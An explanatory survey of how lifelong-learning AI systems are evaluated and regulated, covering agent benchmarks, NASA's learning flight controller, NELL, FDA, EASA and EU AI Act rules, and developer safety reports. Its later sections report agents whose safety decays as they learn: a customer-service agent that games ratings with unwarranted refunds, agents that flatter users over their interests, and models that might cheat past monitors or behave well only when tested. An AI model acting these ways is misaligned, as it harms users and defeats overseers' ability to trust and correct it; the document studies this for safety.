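DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which started in 2018, was the forerunner of the current agent benchmarks. Five teams built learning systems for household robots, drones, simulated driving, open-world exploration and the strategy game StarCraft II. Because scores from such different tasks can't be compared directly, *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) compares each system with its own earlier performance or with a specialist in the same task.

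A *lifetime* in this programme is a series of learning blocks, each devoted to one task, with an evaluation block at the start and after every learning block. During an evaluation block, the system attempts all the tasks with its weights frozen, which produces one row of the performance matrix. A *condensed* scenario gives each task, or each variant of a task, one long learning block. A *dispersed* scenario splits the same experience into three shorter blocks and cycles through the tasks three times, in a different random order each time.

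Baker and colleagues used five measures:

- *Performance maintenance* is the average difference between a task's later scores and its score just after the system last practised it.
- *Forward transfer* is the score on a task the system has not yet learned, measured after it learns a different task and divided by the score before.
- *Backward transfer* is the same ratio for a task the system has already learned.
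- *Relative performance* is the system's total score while learning a task, divided by the total for a specialist that trains on that task alone for as long.
- *Sample efficiency* compares how high the system's scores rise before they level off, and how soon, with the same figures for the specialist. A system that levels off at 90% of the specialist's score after half as much practice gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

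A system passed on performance maintenance if it scored at least 0, and on each of the other metrics if it scored at least 1. Across 18 combinations of system and scenario, the systems met a little over half of these thresholds. They passed on forward transfer in 13 combinations and on performance maintenance in only 3, so they usually used earlier learning to help with new tasks but rarely kept everything they had learned.

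Using several measures changed what the teams built. The household robot team compared two ways of learning to classify objects. The first learned faster, with a sample efficiency of 3.40 against 1.61 for the second, but it forgot more, with a performance maintenance of −20.81 against −0.44. The team continued with the second method, which a test of learning speed alone would have ranked lower.

The driving system shows why component tests are not enough. It combined 11 components, including one that protected old knowledge by making important weights harder to change. When the team reduced that protection to a tenth of its normal strength in the dispersed scenario, average performance maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26. The team's explanation is that the short early blocks left tasks half learned, and strong protection then preserved the half-learned versions. With 15 lifetimes in each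 condition, the rise just missed statistical significance, but an improvement in relative performance from 1.57 to 2.07 and a fall in sample efficiency from 7.07 to 3.23 were both significant. Whether the component helped therefore depended on the schedule of tasks, which a test of the component alone would not have included. For this reason, Baker and colleagues describe lifelong learning as a property of the whole system.

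Baker and colleagues had planned a sixth measure, of how quickly a system regains its old score after a drop and whether it recovers faster with age. The measure failed because some systems never regained their old scores, and others had scores too noisy to show when they had. Ratios also caused problems when a score started near zero. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 gives a transfer ratio of 5, while an equal rise from 0.80 to 0.84 gives 1.05. A safer formula divides the difference between two scores by their sum. For positive scores, the result never exceeds 1, but it is harder to interpret.

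Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 lifetimes for each system, which gives a 90% chance of detecting a departure of one standard deviation from the threshold. They warn that 11 is probably too few.

### PATH-Bench and the order of experience

The DARPA teams mostly randomized the order of tasks. A random order mixes experience that helps with a later task and experience that interferes with it, so their effects can cancel out. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark designed to control this mixture.

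In a small initial trial, four agents worked through the same 50 tasks in two different orders, with three runs for each order. Clin, which writes itself rules about cause and effect, had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other. AWM, which saves reusable workflows, moved from second place to first. Chance may account for part of this, because three runs are few and ranks can change when scores differ only slightly. But results from only one order would not have shown that the ranking was unstable.

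For the benchmark itself, Yang and colleagues took 120 programming tasks and 120 tasks that involve using software tools over several turns of conversation. They left out tasks that strong models already did too well to improve on. Then they estimated how each task affects every other:

1. They gave a language model task B by itself and recorded its score.
2. They gave it task B again with task A as a worked example, and recorded the change.
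3. They repeated this with five seeds and with three different models.
4. If at least two of the models agreed that A raised, lowered or did not change the score on B, they labelled A as helpful, interfering or neutral for B. Otherwise they did not use the pair.

About 85% of the pairs received a label, but this is weak evidence of agreement because three models choosing among three labels at random would produce a majority 78% of the time. A second check is more convincing. When Yang and colleagues gave one model between 3 and 12 helpful programming examples together, its score rose by 8.8 to 13.7 percentage points. Interfering examples lowered it by 9.9 to 15.9 points, and randomly chosen examples raised it by 0.1 to 3.9 points. This model had voted on the labels and is also used by all the agents in the main experiment, so the labels may fit other models less well.

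Each sequence is built around one *probe* task. The agent attempts the probe before it has any experience, learns from five helpful tasks, and attempts the probe again. It then works through 100 more tasks, attempting the probe after every 6 to 12 of them. The agent never learns from its attempts at the probe. The 100 tasks form either a helpful history, in which 70% of them are helpful for the probe, or an interfering history, in which 70% are interfering. Yang and colleagues tested eight agents on 50 sequences for each kind of task and history, with five runs of each sequence.

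Their measures differ from those of Cai and colleagues. Call the first probe score *cold* and the second *warm*. Forward transfer is the average of the later probe scores minus the cold score. Backward transfer is the average rise above the warm score, with falls counted as zero, and forgetting is the average fall below it, with rises counted as zero. It follows that

forward transfer = (warm − cold) + backward transfer − forgetting

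This explains how strong transfer and heavy forgetting can occur together. With interfering histories on the programming tasks, HippoRAG-v2, an agent that looks up records of past tasks, had the highest forward transfer of the eight agents, at 7.03 points. Its forgetting was 16.15 points and its backward transfer 5.99. The formula implies that the five warm-up tasks had raised its score on the probe by about 17 points, and that it then lost about 10. AutoSkill, which builds a collection of skills, had nearly the same forward transfer (6.73 points) with about half the forgetting (7.90 points). Comparing their scores before and after would barely distinguish these two agents, as with the imaginary pair with a final average of 0.70.

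Some measured forgetting is noise. Suppose an agent learns nothing and passes a pass-or-fail probe 70% of the time. If it attempts each probe twice, it will pass first and then fail in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases, and fail first and then pass in another 21%. It would therefore score 21 points for both forgetting and backward transfer. Averaging several runs before comparing them reduces both scores but does not eliminate them. The noise cancels when the two scores are combined, so HippoRAG-v2's net loss of 10 points is better evidence than its 16 points of forgetting.

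Experience did not always help. A version of the model with no memory averaged 70.18% on the sequences with helpful programming histories and 67.67% on those with interfering ones. Four of the eight agents scored lower than this in both conditions. AutoSkill did best, with 73.93% and 71.01%. On the tool tasks, however, AutoSkill scored slightly below the model without memory, and Clin did best. Testing AutoSkill's learning mechanism only on programming would therefore not have shown whether it helps with other tasks.

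The repeated probes also show when the agents' scores fell. Five of the eight agents drifted below their warm scores even in helpful programming histories. All eight did so in interfering ones, where AutoSkill lost 0.80 points and a plain retrieval agent lost 14.28. The changes were much smaller on the tool tasks, and for three agents an interfering history was generally no worse than a helpful one, which casts some doubt on the "helpful" and "interfering" labels for those tasks.

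In a separate experiment with shorter sequences, the most recent tasks mattered most. Seven of the eight agents recovered when five helpful tasks followed five interfering ones, and five agents lost part of their gains when the helpful tasks came first. A single test at the end may therefore reflect the agent's most recent tasks.

Forgetting also means something different for these agents than for a neural network whose weights change. Yang and colleagues added a filter to three of the agents. Before each task, the filter used an extra model call to decide whether to keep, summarise or drop the material the agent had retrieved. It changed nothing in the agent's store, yet it reduced forgetting in every condition, by up to 16.84 points. A filter that dropped everything would also reduce forgetting, since an agent that uses no experience has nothing to lose, but forward transfer improved in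 most conditions too. Much of the loss was therefore probably interference, in which other material kept the agent from using a memory it still had. The filter also lowered AutoSkill's average score on programming by 2 to 3 points.

### EvoPathBench and frozen copies

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced EvoPathBench, in which agents trade in a simulated market whose rules the designers can change at any time. Each learning episode lasts 24 steps, and the agent places orders at three of them. The agent's score is its profit or loss, with penalties for breaking trading limits and for letting its wealth drop too far along the way.

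The benchmark contains 1,800 streams of five episodes each, in three equal groups. *Accumulation* streams use the same kind of market, such as one where prices follow a trend, in all five episodes. *Interference* streams have two episodes with one kind of market and then three with other kinds. *Reversal* streams have three episodes that follow one rule and then two that follow the opposite rule.

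Lin and colleagues save the agent's stored memories or skills before the first of five episodes and after each one, which gives six frozen states per stream. They test a read-only copy of each state on episodes the agent never learns from. The agent that continues along the stream does not see these tests or their results.

These benchmarks use two comparisons to test whether learning caused a change in performance. One compares the agent with a baseline agent that goes through the same sequence of tasks but stores nothing. The other compares the agent with and without its stored skills during the test. If it does equally well without them, they are not the reason for its success.

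SkillBoost, the best of the nine methods tested, beat the baseline by 1.597 points in unseen markets of a familiar kind and by 0.537 points when the designers also changed how the market appeared to the agent or who else was trading. Switching off its skills lowered its score by 1.238 points. SkillOpt beat the baseline by 0.763 points in markets of a familiar kind but scored 0.273 points below it in the changed ones, and switching off its skills made almost no difference on average. Its higher score in the familiar kind of market is therefore weak evidence that it had learned anything generally useful.

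SkillBoost had the best average, but on one stream it learned something that hurt its performance under different conditions. Lin and colleagues took one frozen state from that stream and ran it 50 times on each of two test episodes. It beat the baseline in 43 of 50 runs in the familiar market, but lost to it in 48 of 50 in the changed market.

#### Losses in a minority of streams

The interference streams measure forgetting by comparing the state after the second episode with the state after the fifth. This comparison needs the baseline because randomness in the model's decisions can also lower the score. The baseline stores nothing, so it cannot forget, yet its score fell in 23.6% of cases.

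Eight of the nine learning methods had a smaller average loss than the baseline. The exception was SkillOpt, whose average loss was 1.454 points, against 0.926 for the baseline. SkillOpt had losses slightly less often than the baseline, but they were much larger. In the worst tenth of cases, SkillOpt lost an average of 12.666 points and the baseline 7.461.

Lin and colleagues conclude that losses are concentrated in a minority of streams. Their figures support this, since the worst tenth of cases account for about 87% of SkillOpt's total loss (0.1 × 12.666 / 1.454). But the same calculation gives 81% for the baseline, so concentration alone is not a sign of forgetting. The evidence against SkillOpt is the size of its worst losses. Averages can hide losses, as SkillBoost improved by 0.863 points on average between the two states but declined in 21.3% of cases.

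A small loss can also mean that an agent had little to lose, as with the second imaginary agent. The method SkillX had among the smallest losses but did slightly worse than the baseline in changed markets.

#### Replacing an outdated rule

In the reversal streams, Lin and colleagues test the agent under the new rule after it has seen zero, one and two examples of that rule. After correction for multiple comparisons, no method improved reliably more than the baseline.

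The individual results are therefore only suggestive, but they illustrate why the starting point matters. A method that makes a rule from a single episode improved the most over the two examples, by 0.716 points, but it started 0.628 points below the baseline and finished only 0.088 above it. SkillBoost rose from 0.283 below the baseline to 0.383 above it after one example, then fell back almost to the baseline after the second. If it had been tested only at the end, it would have seemed to have hardly responded to the change.

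One case suggests why this is difficult. Before it saves a set of instructions, SkillBoost writes several candidates and tests them on tasks it has already met. It rejects candidates that do worse on too many past cases. In one stream, it had not yet saved any instructions when the rule changed. The candidate that did best under the new rule improved the score on the new task by 12.141 points but did worse on a task from before the change. SkillBoost rejected it, as designed, and saved nothing.

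Lin and colleagues also tested safeguards of this kind in a simpler agent. The safeguards halved the share of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. They made the agent more cautious but didn't improve its judgment, since its own trials agreed with tests on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time with or without them.

#### Three orders and three winners

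Lin and colleagues also gave three methods the same learning episodes in three orders, with the same tests and seeds. The table shows each method's final lead over the baseline.

| Method | Original order | Reversed order | Third order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consolidated Memory | +0.479 | +2.355 | +2.355 |
| SkillOpt | +5.615 | −3.852 | +0.906 |
| SkillBoost | −0.205 | +5.887 | +0.616 |

A different mechanism does best in each order. These are real agents, but the result matches the two-rule learner: with the same mechanism and the same evidence, the order determines whether learning helps or hurts. The experiment was small, with ten opportunities to update in each order. But in the 50 repeated runs of one SkillBoost state, the standard deviation was about 0.9 points in the familiar market and 0.5 in the changed one, so testing noise alone is unlikely to explain swings of 6 to 9 points.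 Consolidated Memory, which uses a rule only after two episodes support it, varied least.

Like path dependence in model training, this counts against the mechanism view but not the finished-system view, because testing a particular copy of SkillOpt would show whether that copy had gained 5.6 points or lost 3.9.

### StuLife, Continual Learning Exam and Learn2Play Bench

In PATH-Bench and EvoPathBench, tasks affect one another only through what the agent learns. In StuLife, a benchmark by Cai and colleagues, tasks also depend on one another directly. StuLife simulates a college term in 1,284 tasks, from reading the student handbook and choosing courses to sitting final exams. More than 500 of them require the agent to remember something from much earlier, and many require it to act at the right time without a prompt. GPT-5, since replaced by newer models, was the best model tested in 2025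 and scored 17.9 out of 100. The low score could reflect poor memory, poor initiative or both.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on realistic professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare, each with five levels, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. Later levels build on files, preferences and methods from earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the 600 levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. These figures combine learning with ordinary competence, because an agent that cannot pass the first level never gets to use experience on the second. The benchmark also allows testers to start an agent at a later level. Comparing an agent that starts at level 4 with one that has completed the earlier levels would give a better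 estimate of how much the experience helped.

An agent may also seem to learn from experience when it is only recalling its original training. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using 20 newly written text games with hidden rules that no model could have read about. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents play each game five or ten times and keep notes between attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved most, gaining 25.2 points between its early and late attempts, compared with 23.0 for Opus 5.5.

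The 2.2-point difference between those two improvements is weak evidence that Qwen learns better. When Li and colleagues ran the older Opus 5 with no memory between attempts, its score fell by 5.1 points over the same period, although it could not have learned or forgotten anything. Both improvements were more than 20 points, which is far too large to explain by fluctuations of this kind.

### The costs of following a learner

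Filling in the performance matrix for an agent that learns 105 tasks, as in a PATH-Bench sequence, would take 5,565 tests, even if testers retested only the tasks it had already met. Each test can involve many calls to a model. Yang and colleagues avoid most of these tests by retesting only the probe, which takes little more than a dozen tests per sequence.

This saving comes with less information, because a probe shows what happened to only one task. An agent could keep its skill at the probe and lose its skill at everything else. Using different probes in different sequences gives a fair picture of how a method behaves on average, but not the full account of a particular agent that someone about to rely on it would want. A practical compromise would be to choose as probes the few abilities whose loss would do the most damage.

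Even economical designs are expensive. Lin and colleagues' main experiments used 1.8 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), at a list price of about 36,000 yuan. Only about 6% of the tokens were used to write and revise the agents' memories and skills. Most of the rest were used to do the tasks, either for gaining experience or for testing.

Testing can also change the agent. If an agent stores what it did in a test, the next test measures the effect of that practice as well as whatever happened in between. Testing a frozen copy solves this completely, provided the tester can copy everything the agent learns from. Baker and colleagues froze the weights during evaluation blocks, Yang and colleagues stopped agents from storing anything about the probe, and Lin and colleagues tested read-only copies. In Learn2Play Bench and *Continual Learning Exam*, the agent learns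 from the same attempts that produce its score. This is closer to ordinary work, but makes it harder to separate what the agent already knew from what it learned during the test.

A frozen copy cannot relearn. If an agent's score has dropped from 0.80 to 0.50, a frozen test gives the same result whether the agent needs one reminder to recover or has to start again. Testers could make a second copy, leave its learning switched on, give it a little practice and then delete it. This would measure what Baker and colleagues intended their sixth measure to capture, but the noise that made that measure fail would remain.

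A benchmark's result may also depend on the order of its tasks. Five tasks have 120 possible orders, of which Lin and colleagues tried three. Fifty tasks have about 3 × 10⁶⁴, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. *Continual Learning Exam* gives every agent the same sequence, which makes the comparison fair, but a different sequence might have produced a different winner. PATH-Bench's histories are deliberately extreme, with 70% of tasks chosen to help or to interfere. This makes them useful for testing whether an agent is sensitive to its history, but not for predicting how well it will do at a particular company. A better test for that purpose would replay the company's own past tasks in the order they arrived, then in a few other orders to see how much the result changes.

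Perhaps the most serious weakness of these benchmarks is their short "lifetimes". EvoPathBench allows five updates, Learn2Play Bench at most ten attempts, and PATH-Bench about a hundred tasks. An assistant in daily use could exceed all of these within weeks. As its store of memories kept growing, searches might return more irrelevant material. The downward drift in PATH-Bench suggests that this could matter, but a hundred tasks are too few to tell whether the drift levels off.

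One advantage of short lifetimes is that testers can run many of them, which matters if the worst losses are rare. Suppose one lifetime in a hundred ends with the loss of an important ability, such as a skill or a safety precaution. As with repeated training runs, a small sample can easily miss this. A tester who followed 50 independent lifetimes would see no such loss about 61% of the time, and would need to follow about 300 to bring that chance below 5%.

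## Learning systems in use and the rules for approving them

People who approve a learning system for real use cannot first observe it over hundreds of lifetimes. They have usually combined some analysis of the learning mechanism with tests of the whole system and limits on the damage it could do. NASA faced this problem in the 2000s with an aircraft, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University faced a less dangerous version with a program that read the web.

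### An aircraft that learned in flight

NASA's aircraft was a modified F-15 fighter. Its flight controls included a neural network that kept learning during flight and was meant to keep the aircraft flyable after damage or a failure. The controller also included a reference model of how the aircraft should respond to the pilot. The network adjusted its weights to reduce the difference between that response and the actual one.

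Control engineers can prove a good deal about this kind of learning. Take a much simpler controller with one adjustable weight, and suppose that

d*e*/d*t* = −*a* *e* − *w* *x*

d*w*/d*t* = *g* *e* *x*

Here *e* is the error in following the reference model, *w* is the gap between the weight and its ideal value, *x* is the signal the controller responds to, and *a* and *g* are positive constants. The engineer looks for a quantity that never grows, like the energy of a swing with friction. *V* = *e*² + *w*²/*g* works because its rate of change is −2*ae*², which is never positive. If *g* is 4 and the aircraft starts with no error and a gap of 2, then *V* starts at 1, so the error can never exceed 1 and the gap can never exceed 2, whatever the pilot does.

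The proof does not establish the final value of the controller's weight. When *x* is zero, as in steady flight, the weight stops changing at whatever value it has reached, and the next manoeuvre starts it changing again. Two aircraft with the same damage and the same controller can therefore end up with different values of the weight after different flights. The proof also assumes that the equations are exact and that the ideal weight stays fixed. A real aircraft has delays, sensor noise and control surfaces with limited travel, and NASA's network had many weights.

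Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, who worked on checking the system, wrote that such controllers are safe to use only with proper verification. They supplemented analysis with simulation. The engineers also built failure detectors, limiters to reduce the effect of bad commands from the network, and displays for ground staff. *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) lists an 80% limit on structural loads and a limit of half a *g* on sudden sideways acceleration. These limits apply whatever the network has learned, so the engineers could enforce them without listing its possible states.

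Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report mixed results from flights in which the aircraft behaved as if one of its stabilators, the moving tail surfaces, had frozen. With learning switched on, the response in pitch generally improved, but the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll. In this kind of oscillation, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses keep amplifying each other, so testing the network without a pilot would not have exposed the problem.

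In another test, engineers made the aircraft abruptly less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that learning improved the stability margins and brought the aircraft closer to its reference model, but further manoeuvring kept changing the weights. A good result from one manoeuvre therefore came from weights that the next manoeuvre would change. NASA simulated the failures on an undamaged aircraft, so the flights are not evidence that the system would have saved a damaged one.

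### A program that read the web for years

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, started running at Carnegie Mellon in January 2010. It read web pages to collect beliefs (for example, that a certain phrase names a city) and was meant to get better at reading as it went. It learned mostly from its own output, using beliefs it had already accepted to find new patterns of wording, and those patterns to find more beliefs.

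After 67 days NELL held about 242,000 beliefs. Human judges checked a sample and estimated that 74% were correct, which implies that roughly 63,000 were false. Accuracy fell from about 90% for beliefs added in the first third of the run to 71% in the second third and 57% in the last. The overall average therefore overstated the accuracy of the beliefs NELL was adding by the end.

In one well-known mistake, NELL classed "internet cookies" as a baked good. Because people delete both cookies and files, it then inferred that computer files were probably baked goods too. Each step followed the program's normal method. Its designers had foreseen the danger, so they made it combine several ways of extracting facts and gave it rules against putting one thing in two incompatible categories. These safeguards evidently didn't stop the decline, and people later began correcting some of its beliefs.

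*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that NELL had 120 million beliefs, each with a confidence level. The team also tested saved versions of NELL on the same collection of text and found that later versions read more accurately. This is a proper checkpoint test, since the text stayed the same while the learner changed. But the team ran only one NELL, and people corrected it as it learned, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the program.

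Hand-checking millions of beliefs is impossible, and Mitchell and colleagues discuss a way of estimating accuracy from agreement alone. Suppose three methods each classify the same phrases as cities or not, with error rates *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ below one half. If their errors are independent, the rate at which methods 1 and 2 agree, *A*₁₂, satisfies

2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)

The other two pairs give similar equations, and three equations are enough to find three error rates without knowing any correct answers. If every pair agrees 82% of the time, each method is wrong 10% of the time. But the equations assume that the methods make errors independently. Methods that have all learned from the same false belief about cookies will agree with one another, so their estimated error rates will be too low. The estimate is therefore least reliable for errors that spread through the whole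 system, which were NELL's main problem.

A test of NELL's beliefs at day 67 could have revealed the decline without any earlier checkpoint, provided each belief carried its date, because the finished system would then contain the history needed. A neural network's weights carry no dates, so this test can't be used on them.

### Approving future changes in advance

Rules for medical devices used to be designed for fixed products, so a manufacturer that significantly changed a device had to apply for approval again. This is awkward for software that improves with data. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out future changes to a device. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

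A plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how one change might affect another. For example, the plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner. It would state in advance where the images will come from, how the retraining will work and what accuracy the new version must reach. The plan lets the manufacturer release the new version without another application only if it reaches that accuracy. A change that gives the device a new medical purpose always needs a new application.

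The FDA is thus approving a learning mechanism that includes people and tests. Dietterich's junk-mail company was in a similar position, since it had to choose an algorithm before its products existed. The plan also requires every version to pass an end-state test, so it doesn't rely on evaluating the mechanism alone.

The way the manufacturer writes the tests can create two weaknesses. First, if each version may be up to one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points without failing a test. Comparing each version with the one originally approved would prevent this. Second, an inadequate version can pass by luck. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer retrains and retests until something passes, the chance that at least one of 14 inadequate versions passes is 51%. A plan therefore needs fresh test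 data and either a limit on attempts or a stricter threshold after each failure.

### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious. Its concept paper of March 2024 describes *learning assurance*, a set of checks on how a developer produces a model and on the model itself. In November 2025 the agency built on this guidance with a formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation.

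Aviation software normally follows a V-shaped process, with requirements down one side and matching tests up the other. Learning assurance turns the V into a W by adding a second cycle for data and training. The developer has to show that the data cover the conditions in which the system will operate, then document the choice of architecture and training method. The guidance distinguishes the learning algorithm's stability under small changes in the training data, which is the property Elmecker-Plakolm certified, from the stability of the trained model, whose output should change little when its input changes slightly.

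The difference matters because either property can hold without the other. A training method could reliably produce models whose outputs all change drastically when there is a speck on the camera. Each run of another method could produce a model that responds smoothly to small input changes, but the models could differ from run to run, as the parentheses networks did. EASA's guidance calls for evidence on both properties.

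Developers then check the *inference model*, the version converted to run on the aircraft's own hardware, since conversion can change its behaviour. They also arrange to record data in operation. But the guidance covers only models that have stopped learning by the time of approval, so it would exclude NASA's controller, which was useful because it learned in flight. EASA has made verification easier by ruling out the hardest systems. This is reasonable for passenger aircraft, but it does not address how to verify systems that have to adapt.

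### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, allows systems to keep learning. Its strictest requirements apply to *high-risk* uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must show that the system meets these requirements, in a procedure called a conformity assessment. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

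A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's approach, although the Act specifies much less about how to test each new version. Providers also have to guard against *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later learning. A hiring program that learns from who got the job may be learning from its own recommendations.

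High-risk systems must keep automatic logs. Providers have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and normally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

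| | Learning mechanism | End state | Over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA change plans | Retraining and update procedure, approved beforehand | Each new version, against criteria set beforehand | Monitoring and records of versions |
| EASA learning assurance | Data, training process, stability of the algorithm | Trained model, then the version on the aircraft | Recorded operation; no learning in use |
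| EU AI Act | Documented future changes; control of feedback loops | Accuracy and robustness before sale | Logs, monitoring, incident reports |

None of the three requires anyone to examine checkpoints from the original training run. They track a system across versions and during use, which gives a coarse record of its learning trajectory. That record is adequate for products that change a few times a year, but an AI agent can change after every task by saving a note, and its developer may not think of the result as a new version.

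### Agents that became less safe as they learned

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what such changes do to safety. They studied agents that improve themselves by retraining their models, storing memories, making tools, or rearranging the steps in which they work. In each case the changes were meant to improve performance on ordinary tasks, and nobody was trying to corrupt the agent.

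For memory, the researchers used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked on a set of real software bugs for three rounds and distilled its experience into strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt. Without them, it refused 99.4% of the requests and complied successfully with 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and complied successfully with 20.6%. In the remaining 25% it neither refused nor succeeded, so refusals fell by more than successful compliance rose.

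The agent's weights were the same in both tests, so a safety test of the model alone would have missed the change. The content of the strategies may not have been responsible, because any long block of coding advice might make a model treat the next request as another coding job. Comparing the agent's strategies with equally long advice from another source would tell these explanations apart.

#### Gradual and sudden decline

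Two experiments followed safety over time. In the first, models wrote their own coding problems and trained on their solutions for 200 steps, and the researchers tested them with harmful requests every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout, even though the training problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. These were base models, which have not had the usual safety training, so safety might decline at a different rate in a finished assistant.

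The second experiment gave a customer-service agent 100 rounds of simulated conversations and let it store its experiences. Its behaviour was steady up to round 50 and collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, between those rounds it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

This is unusually direct evidence that the whole learning trajectory needs evaluating. A thorough test at round 50 would have been accurate for the agent at that point but badly misleading about its behavior ten rounds later. The evidence is thin, though, with only ten test questions at each point. The logs also did not prove that the refund caused the collapse. Switching off that one memory, as Lin and colleagues did with stored skills, could test whether it did.

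A larger experiment used 40 cases in which the researchers wrote the agents' memories. In one, a medical agent had records of good feedback for reassuring users, and it reassured a user who had been shot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, chose the action with the best past ratings over the user's real interests in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, none of the models did so in any of the cases. The experiment shows that misleading memories can cause even leading models to act badly, but not how often agents would form such memories on their own.

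#### Safe tools in unsafe hands

The tool experiment gave agents two similar tasks in a row. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking files, then have to unpack a file that could contain a trap. Across eight models and 25 cases, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. This total includes 34.5% in which the tool was vulnerable and 31.0% in which the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, for example by skipping a check. A component test of every tool would therefore have missed almost half of the failures. But some of these agents might have been just as careless without any earlier experience, so the full 65.5% cannot be attributed to learning.

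Agents also failed to notice malicious code hidden in tools from the internet. The best model refused only 7.28% of 371 such samples. This weakness was there from the start and was not the result of a decline. A plain instruction to check for safety raised that model's refusals to 69.0%.

In the case of work procedures, an agent that began with a single attempt at each coding task could rearrange its procedure over 20 rounds, and it settled on making three attempts and choosing the best. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and its successful compliance rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. If the three attempts were independent and the agent refused only when all three did, refusals would fall to 0.363³, or 4.8%, which is close to the observed rate. Refusals fell because the new procedure gave the model three chances and tended to pick the most detailed answer, not because the model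 had become more willing to do harm. An engineer who understood this mechanism could have predicted the decline without observing it.

Simple remedies improved safety but did not restore it to its original level. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%.

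*Alignment Tipping Process*, an October 2025 study, also found that agents abandoned their initial restraints when experience rewarded them for doing so. It used different tasks and smaller models, so it supports the general finding but does not replicate these numbers. The models in both studies are now more than a year old, and current models may have quite different rates.

### How Anthropic assesses its models

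Developers of large models have their own reasons to examine training as well as the finished model, and Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments for doing so. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), released with Claude Mythos Preview, covers checks on the model's training environments and data. Staff also tried to get past the company's monitoring of reinforcement learning to find out what it would miss.

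The same document describes a risk of testing during training. If a monitor catches a model cheating at one checkpoint and developers use its results to train the model not to cheat, the model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't catch. If the monitor later flags nothing, either could be true. Using evidence from the trajectory to correct the learner can therefore make that evidence unreliable for later judgements. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training altogether.

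Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, brings these kinds of evidence together. One part argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and *pervasive*, meaning that it affects their behaviour across all kinds of situation. The argument draws on four sources, and Anthropic gives each a strength:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
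- Experiments in which staff deliberately designed bad training processes make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The particular training that these models received makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The assessment of the finished models makes it "unlikely".

Anthropic therefore relies less on its knowledge of the training process than on its tests of the result. The four sources support one another only to the extent that they can fail independently. If models can recognise a test and behave well for it, that undermines both the assessment of the finished models and the good record of earlier ones, which passed similar tests. The report lists this among its limitations.

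For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic relies more on limiting the harm. It reviews models before staff may use them, monitors their use inside the company, and blocks some actions. NASA's limits on load and acceleration served a similar purpose.

Anthropic has already changed one of its risk ratings because of events after testing. In February 2026 it rated the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing its models' recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The models were not learning during those incidents, so the incidents were a longer and more realistic test of finished systems, but they provide little evidence of how the behaviour developed.

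### An outside evaluator's judgement

Anthropic sent its internal version of the August report to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presented METR's conclusions in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training.

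They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

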